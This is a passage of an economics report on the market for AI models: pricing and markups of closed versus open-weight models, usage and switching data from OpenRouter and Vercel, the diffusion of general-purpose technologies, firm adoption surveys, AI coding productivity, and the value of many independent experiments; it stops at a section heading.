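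The access fee is mostly a future possibility. Developers generally charge businesses by the token, so a small firm can start with a few dollars. High usage fees are the more immediate concern, and there is now a good deal of evidence on them.

### Falling prices and a lasting premium

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices for several hundred models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to models from many developers. It also uses OpenRouter usage figures from 2025 and records of business customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. It compares models of similar ability using an index that combines eight tests. Many of OpenRouter's customers are young software companies, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent usage, so its customers are not typical of the economy.

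The price of using the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. A secure monopolist would have had little reason to pass on so much of the savings. But the change in markups can't be inferred from prices alone, because costs fell as well. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the cost of running open-weight models fell between sixfold and fiftyfold over three years.

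The average price customers paid per token didn't fall in the same way. During 2025 they paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. They switched to better models as these appeared, so most of their benefit came from higher quality.

Open-weight models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same measured ability. Competition between hosts explains part of this gap. Fourteen open-weight models each had at least ten hosts in late 2025, while most closed models had only one seller. When several clouds sold the same closed model, they nearly always charged the same price. Sellers also tended to keep a closed model's launch price until a successor replaced it. In a typical week, 5.5% of prices for open-weight models changed, compared with 1.8% for closed models.

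Monopoly profit may explain only part of the gap. If a closed model costs $10 and a similar open-weight one costs $1, the closed model's markup is tenfold only if both cost $1 to run and customers value them equally. The closed model may need more computing for each answer, and it may be more reliable in ways the eight tests don't capture. Still, the gap shows that closed developers can charge a premium and keep most of their customers, which a seller of an ordinary commodity can't do.

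Despite that premium, no model kept its lead for long. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February of that year. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first among developers at some point in 2025. All ten of the leading models listed in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) in spring 2026 had dropped out of the top ten by September 9, according to OpenRouter.

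Customers who adopt a new model often switch from the same developer's previous one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of the main rivals' models fell little. Many customers seem to have settled on Anthropic before choosing a particular model. Turnover among models therefore overstates how easily developers lose customers.

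### How much use responds to price

High AI prices move money from customers to developers. They also reduce output by preventing useful work, but this loss is small if people would use about the same amount of AI at lower prices, and larger if they would use far more.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how usage responds to price by comparing companies that hosted the same open-weight model on the same day. When a host cut its price by 10%, its usage rose by about 11%, a *price elasticity* of 1.11. Some of that increase came from customers switching from other hosts, so total use of AI must have risen by less. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so customers' decisions don't account for all of the increase.

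On this evidence, a price cut lasting a few days brings little new work. Firms need months to find a use for AI, build a product around it and persuade people to buy it, so the response over several years could be much larger. Token use grew enormously as prices fell, which is consistent with a larger long-run response, although better models also contributed. Daily price data can't establish the long-run elasticity, which matters most for economic growth.

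Most firms on Azure also weren't comparing many models. In mid-2025, slightly more than half used only one in a given month, and most of those that used several gave more than 90% of their work to one of them. This could give a developer some freedom to raise its price. But large customers now use many models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that the heaviest workloads on its service, which connects applications to models from many developers, use more than 30 on average.

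### Why customers kept paying more

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used OpenRouter data from May to September 2025 to ask how much customers could have saved. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens and took 96% of revenue. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with 23 cents for open-weight models. Measured ability differed much less. On a test of graduate-level science, the open-weight models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones.

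For each closed model in each week of the summer, Nagle and Yue looked for an open-weight model that scored higher and cost less. They calculated that if everyone had switched to these models, average prices would have fallen by about 71% and scores would have risen by about 14%. To estimate savings for the whole market, they multiplied their median saving of 70.6% by $35.1 billion, a figure for global spending in 2025 extrapolated from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies, and got $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market's size and the savings rate gave totals from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

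This estimate is a large extrapolation from a marketplace that handled about 1% of spending or less. Nagle and Yue think it may be too low, because people who choose OpenRouter are probably more willing than others to change models. That is plausible, but the cheaper models may also be less suitable for other customers' tasks.

The estimate is also weaker evidence about open weights than it first appears. Nagle and Yue calculated that users of open-weight models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more if those models had not existed, because cheap closed models could have done most of the same work. Many customers could therefore have saved money by switching to a newer closed model, and part of the $24.8 billion comes from people continuing to use old models.

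Savings of $24.8 billion also would not add that much to output, because most of the savings would be revenue that developers no longer received. A country that imports AI would gain from paying less, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model. The world would gain mainly from the extra work that people did with cheaper AI, and it might lose if developers cut their research.

Nagle and Yue suggest several reasons why customers didn't switch, one of which is that the tests miss something important. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers should divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. Its own example doesn't quite work, since a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries is still 25% cheaper. But the method gives striking results with the scores Amazon published for Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

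If each attempt with Kimi costs a sixth as much as one with Fable, Kimi costs 84% less per completed task on the coding test, where the two models succeed about equally often. On very long tasks, Fable succeeds about five and a half times as often, and Kimi's advantage shrinks to about 8%. Checking all the failed attempts could easily cost more than that saving. PitchBook adds that errors in interpreting a task tend to recur, so retrying helps less than the calculation implies. Fable, the closed model, may therefore be worth its higher price for long, difficult tasks but a waste of money for short pieces of code.

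Switching itself can also be expensive. Companies adapt their instructions and software to one model and must test everything again when they change to another. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports Nagle's view that these costs are real, vary greatly between firms and are not included in the $25 billion. Some buyers also want an established supplier they can hold responsible when something goes wrong.

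Nagle has met companies that avoid open-weight models because they mistakenly believe the models will make their private data public. They can run such a model on their own machines without the data leaving the building. Some managers may not know that a cheaper model has caught up, or may choose a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for it.

### How usage changed in 2026

Many customers did switch in 2026, which helps to separate these explanations. The investor Tunguz reported that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that he could classify as open or closed. OpenRouter's own figures support the claim that open-weight models lead there by volume. In a week of late October, eight of its ten most-used models came from developers known mainly for open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent and Nvidia. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's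 Claude Opus 5.5, handled about 14% of the top ten's tokens.

The lead is smaller when measured by the number of requests. In the week beginning October 19, DeepSeek received 26.5% of requests and Z.ai 10.7%. Together with Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral, MiniMax and Tencent, the developers with a strong open-weight business received about 48%. OpenAI received 18.5% and Anthropic 5.5%. Two of the ten most-used models by tokens were free versions, which people may use for work they would not pay for.

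OpenRouter is still a small part of the market. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates the company's yearly revenue at $140 million as of July. If that is all commission, and OpenRouter still keeps about 5.5% of what customers spend, they spend roughly $2.5 billion a year through it, or about 3% of Anthropic's annual sales rate in October.

A similar change occurred on Vercel's service. Open-weight models handled 11% of its tokens in April and 29% in June but took less than 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that they reached 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending in July. Their share of tokens reached 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

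These shares imply that a token from an open-weight model cost at most about a tenth as much as one from a closed model in June, and about 18% as much in July. Some customers had probably begun to use larger open-weight models, which are not especially cheap. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight model near the frontier cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the cheapest cost about 90% less. The 90% discount that Demirer and colleagues measured in 2025 may therefore not apply to the most capable open-weight models.

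DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index June 2026* (2026). Such a fast change suggests that switching models does not take months of work in every case, and that high switching costs do not hold all customers in place. But a few heavy users can move a large share of tokens. Constellation Research reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in June, so inertia or caution may still have mattered for the rest.

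Quality seems to matter most where the work is expensive. In May, Anthropic received 70% to 80% of Vercel customers' spending on coding agents, back-office agents and building applications with AI. The average price customers paid per token rose by almost 20% that month, even as DeepSeek grew. Many customers sent simple work to cheap models and difficult work to expensive ones. Informed buyers would do this if closed models were better at difficult tasks, which suggests that Nagle and Yue's explanations based on ignorance account for less of the premium than they might have in 2025.

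Competition from open-weight models therefore limits prices more for some tasks than for others. A closed developer that charges far too much for translation will quickly lose the work. It has more freedom to raise prices for long scientific or programming tasks, where its main competitors are other closed developers. If those developers merged or stopped competing, Athey and Scott Morton's single supplier would describe that part of the market more realistically.

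### Profits from chips, clouds, models and applications

High prices for models don't necessarily mean high profits for the companies that train them. OpenAI was still making heavy losses in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic roughly broke even. Much of what they collect goes to the owners of data centres. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. Cloud providers earn good profits overall. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on sales of $33.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025, a margin of about 35%, though this includes storage, databases and other services that have little to do with AI. Cloud providers are also buying chips and buildings years before they earn revenue from them, so they will lose money on some of these if demand disappoints.

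The makers of advanced chips have the clearest profits. Nvidia reported net income of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Its gross margin of about 73% means it sold its products for nearly four times what they cost to make, not counting research and other overheads. More such sales are likely, because part of what Anthropic has since promised to spend on computing will pay for chips, whether Anthropic or a cloud company buys them.

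Profits from applications are harder to identify. Companies such as Microsoft and Google earn some of the largest, but don't report them separately from other software. Nagle and Yue expect much of AI's value to arise in applications, and think the firms that build them will probably keep a good part of it. Those firms might not keep it for long, since a competitor can buy the same model and build a similar product. If profits on applications are low, users could get the benefit through lower prices.

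Users seem to keep a substantial share of the gains. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that chatbots such as ChatGPT provide $97 billion of *consumer surplus*, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. The estimate relies on surveys, so it depends on how well people can judge how much they would have to be paid to give up a chatbot. It still shows that a developer's accounts may leave out much of the benefit of its product.

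Chip makers' profits limit how much customers can gain from open weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed developer charges $10 for a piece of work and pays $3 to rent the chips. If anyone could host an equally good model, competition would push the price towards $3. But the lower price would also increase demand for the work, and so for chips. If chip makers couldn't expand production quickly, the rental cost might rise to $6. Customers would then save $4 of the $7 that the developer had been adding, and the owners and makers of chips would take the other $3. The separate markups that chip makers, cloud companies and developers charge can also add up. Customers would get more of the benefit if the supply of chips grew, or if more companies could make good ones.

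## How a general-purpose technology spreads through an economy

How developers and their customers divide the gains from AI also affects how large those gains become. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg explained why in *General Purpose Technologies 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995). When the maker of a general-purpose technology improves it, other firms have more to gain from inventing uses for it, and those new uses give the maker more to gain from improving it further. But each side ignores the other's gains when deciding how much to invest, so both invest too little.

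### When the maker and the users wait for each other

Suppose a developer can upgrade its model for 200. The upgrade would add 3 to the value of each of 100 applications, but the firm behind each application would first have to spend 0.5 adapting it. The total gain is 300 and the total cost is 250, so the upgrade is worth making.

If the developer captures 40% of the gain, it collects 120, less than the 200 it needs, and won't build the upgrade. If it captures 90%, each firm keeps only 0.3, less than the 0.5 it has to spend to adapt its application, so no firm adapts and the developer collects nothing. Both sides invest only if the developer's share is between two thirds, where it collects 200, and five sixths, where each firm keeps 0.5. Higher adaptation costs narrow this range.

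| Cost of adapting each application | Lowest share at which the developer builds | Highest share at which firms adapt | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 50 |
| 0.8 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 20 |
| 1.0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 66.7% | 60.0% | −20 |

When all applications are alike, some division of the gain will get any worthwhile upgrade built, but when they differ, there may be no such division. Suppose 79 applications cost 0.5 each to adapt and 21 cost 1.5 each. The upgrade would still leave society 29 better off, but the 21 firms will adapt only if the developer takes no more than half the gain, which is too little to pay for the upgrade. If the developer serves only the other 79, it needs 84.4% of their gain, slightly more than they will accept, so it doesn't build the upgrade. It could solve the problem by charging the 21 firms less, provided it knew which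 firms they were and could stop them from reselling. A developer that controls access can do this more easily than one that has published its weights.

The firms also depend on one another. At a share of 70%, the developer earns 210 if all 100 adapt but only 199.5 if five do not, so the other 95 can lose the upgrade because of those five. Expectations matter too, because firms are reluctant to prepare for an upgrade that may never come, and the developer is reluctant to build one if firms aren't preparing for it. A large, dependable buyer can break the deadlock, as the American military and space programmes did for early semiconductors.

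Publishing a model's weights reduces the developer's share but can make adaptation cheaper. Whether openness helps therefore depends partly on how much of the cost of adaptation comes from restrictions on the model rather than from the adopting firm's own data, staff and habits.

### Why electricity took forty years

Adaptation to electricity, the case that economists cite most often, was slow and expensive. The first central power stations opened in New York and London in 1882. Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share passed half only around 1920, and annual productivity growth in manufacturing then rose about five percentage points above its rate in the previous decade. David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the growth in electric motors.

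A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners used an electric motor to turn the same shafts, which saved little. The larger savings came once each machine had its own motor, because builders could then build lighter, single-storey factories and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But an owner with a sound old factory had little reason to tear it down, and architects and engineers needed years to learn how to design the new ones.

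Limited access also contributed to the delay, because electricity remained expensive until large central stations lowered its price. Most of these stations were regional monopolies, and state governments came to regulate their rates. Factories gained a great deal from power that others produced and controlled, which suggests that a technology can be widely used without its source being widely owned. But customers must be able to rely on its price and terms when they rebuild around it.

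The delay may be shorter for AI. A firm can start using a model on computers it already owns, whereas a factory needed wires, motors and often a new building to use electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that US firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, and that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era. The historical record supports expecting some delay, but not of any particular length.

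### The productivity J-curve

A new general-purpose technology can lower productivity before raising it. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's growth model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, people first put resources into complementary inputs, and output grows slowly or declines until enough of those inputs exist. In their *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), sectors adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption sets off its own cycle, and sustained growth comes at the end.

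Some of the early fall in productivity is a measurement error, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and their firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90. The ten have built something valuable, but statisticians don't count a better way of working as output, so they record a 10% fall in productivity. Later the ten return to production, and all 100 employees make 115 units. Measured productivity then rises 28%, although the firm produces only 15% more than it did at the start, and some of that gain is the return on its earlier investment. Measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, and its graph looks like a J.

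Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that if official statistics had counted such investments in computers and software, American productivity would have been 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. But the J-curve can also be used to excuse bad investments, because productivity falls in the same way when firms waste money on a technology that doesn't work. Only the later rise distinguishes the two. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues found some evidence of that rise among American manufacturers. Firms that adopted AI tended to lose productivity at first and do better later. The study covered older systems, such as machine vision, that need more equipment and preparation than a chatbot.

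### Inventing a technology or spreading it

If complementary investment matters this much, the country that invents a technology may not gain the most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a country gets further ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries over several decades than by dominating a new, fast-growing industry. Many other accounts attribute economic power to that dominance and the monopoly profits it brings. To spread the technology widely, a country needs many ordinary engineers and technicians, and links between them and the researchers at the frontier.

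He tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the early nineteenth century, Britain's rivals had strong scientific elites, but Britain had more people who could build, install and repair iron machinery. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, while the United States trained many mechanical engineers and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. The United States, rather than Germany, overtook Britain. In the 1980s, Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and some semiconductors. But American firms used computers in more of the economy, helped by a much larger supply of software engineers.

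Three cases can't rule out other explanations. The United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources, and Japan went through a financial crisis and then a long decline in its working-age population. The decisive technology of an era is also easier to pick out afterwards than at the time. In Ding's last case, the United States both invented and spread much of the computer technology, so the advantage of inventing it is hard to separate from the advantage of spreading it.

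Another difficulty in applying the argument to AI is that a developer or its government can cut off a closed model overnight, so a country that adopts AI widely without making any could lose the benefit. Countries that were behind in machine tools could usually buy them, copy them or hire people who knew how to make them. Ding's evidence supports getting AI into many firms, but it is less useful for deciding whether those firms should rent the model or hold a copy.

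### Who was using AI in 2026

American firms were still early in this process. In the Census Bureau's survey covering late September and early October 2026, 24.6% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. AI use was most common among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the survey and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, and between 21% and 24% for every size group below 50. Firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nineteen.

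Differences between sectors were about as large. In early May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, but only about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted replied, so the results could be biased if AI users were more or less likely to reply than other firms.

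Other American surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey in which 41% of individuals said they used generative AI at work. A survey of senior managers produced a figure of 78% when weighted by employment. Firm size, which TechInformed gives as the explanation, accounts for only part of the gap. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but 56.2% of employment, yet when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census survey by employment, the rate rose only from 18% to 32%. Most of the difference must therefore come from whom the surveys asked and what they counted as use.

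In the European Union, AI use among firms with at least ten employees rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu. Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe* (2026) reports that by 2025, 62% of these firms in information and communication used AI, compared with 17% in manufacturing. The gap in use between large and small firms grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025, according to AI World.

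AI use differs widely between countries, even though their firms can buy much the same models. In 2025, 42.0% of firms in Denmark used AI but only 5.2% in Romania, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In 2026 the rate reached 55% in Finland, up 17 points, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In Latvia it was 18.5%, up about six points. *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), from Latvia's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, puts the rate at 62.9% for large firms and 15.3% for small ones. Large Latvian firms were therefore more likely to use AI than Finnish firms overall, so Latvia's low overall rate is hard to blame on access to models.

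Developers' usage data show even larger differences between countries. Anthropic reported in its Economic Index of September 2025 that Claude use in Singapore was about 4.6 times what the country's working-age population would predict, and in India about a quarter of the predicted level. These figures cover only one company's products, and many Indians may use a competitor's free chatbot. Income also matters, because people in India must work far more hours than people in Singapore to pay for a subscription priced in dollars.

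### What firms say is stopping them

Few firms that don't use AI cite its price as the reason. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, reports that among European firms that had considered AI but not adopted it, 70.3% cited a lack of expertise, 53.6% cited legal uncertainty, and 17.8% said AI was not useful to them. Among firms with 50 to 249 employees, 10.5% named a lack of expertise as an obstacle and 5.7% named cost, according to Euronews (2026). These shares are probably lower because many firms of that size had never considered AI.

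The answers change when a survey includes firms that have shown no interest in AI. Among North Carolina businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months, about 63% said it did not apply to their business, according to the state's Department of Commerce. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge, 22% privacy or security, and 7% cost. Some of the 63% may be right. Others may not know of a use because nobody has yet made the complementary invention their trade needs, which would look like a lack of interest in the survey.

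These surveys suggest that a lower price would not by itself lead most firms that don't use AI to adopt it. They are weaker evidence against other ways of widening access. For example, running a model on a firm's own machines could remove some privacy worries, which the surveys don't classify as an access problem. The answers also leave out firms that already use a little AI and would use much more if it were cheaper, as well as start-ups that don't exist yet.

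Of the North Carolina businesses that used AI, 63% had made no operational changes to support it, 16% had introduced new workflows and 16% had trained staff, according to the same department. These limited changes are consistent with the findings of *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

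In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) finds higher labour productivity where more European firms use AI, especially for recognising images and automating processes. But Yotzov and colleagues found that already more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so some of this link may run from productivity to adoption.

### From more code to finished software

Programming is a good field for separating the effect of access to AI from the effects of everything else a firm needs, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had been about as active a year earlier, and followed them for 30 weeks.

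In one study, autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Interactive agents, which write code alongside the person, brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and autonomous agents, which complete a task alone, brought it to 180%. But the increase shrank at almost every step between writing code and releasing it. The number of projects people worked on rose by only about 50%, and the number of *releases*, or finished versions packaged for users, rose by 30%.

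| Stage of work | Added by autocomplete | Added by interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

People may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would exaggerate its measured effect. To check, Demirer, Musolff and Yang applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI. Commits by Docker adopters settled 23% above their earlier level, compared with 109% for adopters of interactive agents.

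They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, *X*, with human work such as reviewing and testing, *H*. Their estimates from autocomplete imply roughly this formula, with every quantity starting at 1:

*Y* = (0.75*X*⁻³ + 0.25*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents come from an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human review. Doubling *X* raises the stage's output by 43%, and multiplying *X* by ten raises it by 59%, about the most that extra code alone can achieve. If *X* doubles and human capacity grows by half, output rises by 81%. The same growth in human capacity without more code raises output by only 7%. After all five later stages, the 228% increase in code from autocomplete raises releases by about 9%, close to the 10% in the data. Unlimited code would raise releases by less than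 10%.

Interactive agents did better because they also help with later stages. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, increased releases by 29%, while two competing tools had almost no effect on them. Claude Code's effect on commits among early users also rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in late 2025. A better model may therefore remove some bottlenecks that a cheaper copy of an older model would not, though the people who chose Claude Code may have been more skilled.

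More app releases did not bring more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but together the new apps attracted no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people didn't find them.

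Their figures may understate the gains in other respects. They exclude software that companies write for themselves, and they count releases without measuring improvements in what each one contains. Agents have also improved since the data ended in early 2026. Software may still be a favourable case, since programmers can test their work quickly and already keep it in a form that AI can use, whereas a hospital or a builder has more to reorganise.

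Wider access is therefore likely to raise output soonest in firms that already have organised data, capable staff and spare capacity to check the results. Many of those firms are large, so equal access could at first widen the gap between them and small firms. Other firms gain little from a cheaper model until they train their staff and change how they work. But they have little reason to do so until they can count on having a good model, so access can be worth providing before the gains appear.

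AI might eventually do some of the reorganising itself. Firms usually need years to build new processes and know-how. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) suggests, as a question for research, that agents could shorten that time by creating the knowledge they need to work together. Chatterji works at OpenAI. If agents can learn how a firm works and redesign its processes, access to a strong model would supply some of the skills that firms now say they lack.

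## Many independent experimenters

Firms that redesign their work around AI are partly guessing, because nobody knows in advance which products and methods will succeed. One argument for distributed access is that it lets more firms try their own ideas. This makes it more likely that one of them will find a very good idea, which the rest can then copy.

### Paying for several attempts

Richard Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) examined when the US Air Force should pay several teams to develop competing designs. It concluded that this makes most sense when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

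Suppose approach A has a 60% chance of working and approach B has a 50% chance, and the two would fail for unrelated reasons. If two teams both work on A, they succeed 60% of the time. If one of them switches to B, the chance that at least one team succeeds rises to 80%.

Competition can encourage a team to switch to B. If the teams compete for one market worth 100, and split it when both succeed, each expects to earn 30 when both work on A. A team that switches to B expects 35, because it sometimes succeeds alone and gets the whole market. If the teams served separate markets, neither would have a reason to choose B, which is less likely to succeed.

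Nelson was advising a single large buyer, the Air Force, which could have paid for both A and B. His argument therefore supports having many attempts more than having many independent decision-makers. The case for independence rests more on Friedrich Hayek's point that much useful knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, some of whom may know of an approach C that the Air Force doesn't.

### Frey's history of centralised systems

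The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, argues that centralised systems are good at refining known technology but bad at exploring new technology. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space, but fell behind in computers. According to Science|Business' *US and China risk technological stagnation*, it had more scientists than the United States and spent more on research during the Cold War, so a lack of resources does not explain well why it fell behind. Frey contrasts Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's centrally run electronics city, with Silicon Valley, where people could leave one firm and start another.

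Japan is a less extreme case. By 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two thirds of its industrial research went into improving production processes. Frey thinks its close-knit groups of companies suited this kind of work but not software, where the main task was to find new products. Coordinated economies in Western Europe also grew quickly after the war, while they were catching up with the United States. Southern Europe then stagnated during the computer revolution. In America, antitrust cases pushed IBM to sell software separately from its machines and broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, and both changes made room for new firms.

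Some centrally directed projects did explore, however. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, followed Nelson's strategy under military command. Its leaders didn't know the best way to obtain the material for the bombs, so they tried three ways of enriching uranium and also made plutonium. AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor while its parent company was still a monopoly. Centralised China developed cast iron and printing long before Europe did, as Publishers Weekly points out in its review of Frey's *How Progress Ends*.

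The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, and its leaders could tell whether they had met it. Central direction is harder when nobody knows what the product should be. The US Defense Department funded the computer network ARPANET so that researchers could share expensive machines, but its users soon began emailing each other. Central funding and independent use worked well together there. Frey doesn't dismiss central organisation either. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How Progress Ends* describes his book as being about a recurring tension between exploring new technology and scaling it up. Giant corporations with top-down management drove much of America's industrialisation between 1870 and 1920, according to Shaastra's *Innovate or perish*.

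Frey's cases also differ in many ways besides centralisation. The Soviet Union suppressed private business, had no useful market prices and lacked access to much foreign technology. A closed AI developer has rivals, and its customers can try thousands of uses without its approval for each one. The Soviet comparison fits better when a developer decides which products others may build, or when only a few partners can use the model.

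Frey's evidence from AI is out of date. He cites a score of about 5% for large language models on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, to suggest that making models bigger would not be enough, but OpenAI's o3 had already scored about 76% in December 2024. He also says Microsoft and OpenAI hold about 70% of the commercial market, but Anthropic's revenue had passed OpenAI's by the third quarter of 2026. A few large developers have therefore explored more successfully than he expected, at least in building models. His argument may still hold for finding uses for them, which depends more on knowledge that the developers don't have.

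### When 100 attempts are worth 16

The best of many attempts is worth more on average than a single attempt, but the benefit shrinks if the attempts are alike. Suppose the value of each attempt is an independent random draw from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One attempt is then worth 0 on average, the best of two 0.56, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of 100 about 2.51.

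Nelson's conditions follow from these numbers. If one standard deviation is worth $1 million, making ten attempts instead of one raises the expected best by $1.54 million. The nine extra attempts are worthwhile if each costs less than about $171,000. If outcomes are ten times as uncertain, each extra attempt can cost ten times as much and still be worthwhile.

Now suppose the attempts have something in common, such as advice from the same model. The value of attempt *i* can be written as

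*X*ᵢ = √ρ × *Z*₀ + √(1 − ρ) × *Z*ᵢ

where *Z*₀ is luck that all the attempts share, *Z*ᵢ is luck that belongs to one attempt, and ρ is the correlation between any two attempts. All the *Z*s are independent standard normal draws. Picking the best attempt can't improve the shared part, because it is the same for all of them, and its average is 0. Only the individual part helps, so

expected best of *n* correlated attempts = √(1 − ρ) × expected best of *n* independent attempts

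Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to derive the correlated case from the independent one in this way. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 100 attempts is 0.707 × 2.51, or about 1.77, which is about the same as the expected best of 16 independent attempts.

The table extends the example with an approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

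| Attempts | Expected best if independent | Expected best at a correlation of 0.5 | Independent attempts that do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | about 4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | about 16 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | about 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 3.44 | about 2,000 |

A million people who use one model may therefore explore far less than a million independent people would. Adding people makes up for similarity very slowly. Matching 100 independent attempts would take about 3,000 attempts with a correlation of 0.5. Bad advice from the model would also harm all the attempts at once, which may leave no good alternative to copy.

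But the correlation depends on who uses the model and what they use it for. A shipyard and a seed laboratory have different problems, data and staff, so their attempts may have little in common. Two start-ups that ask the model for a business idea are more likely to get similar answers. AI can also make each attempt better. In the example with 100 attempts, a model that raised the correlation from 0 to 0.5 would still improve the best attempt if it raised the average by more than about three quarters of a standard deviation.

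The best attempt matters most to growth when others can copy it, as with a new drug or a better way to run a warehouse. But if 100 firms serve 100 different towns, the economy gets the sum of what they produce, and correlation among their results doesn't lower the expected sum.

### Does AI make ideas more alike?

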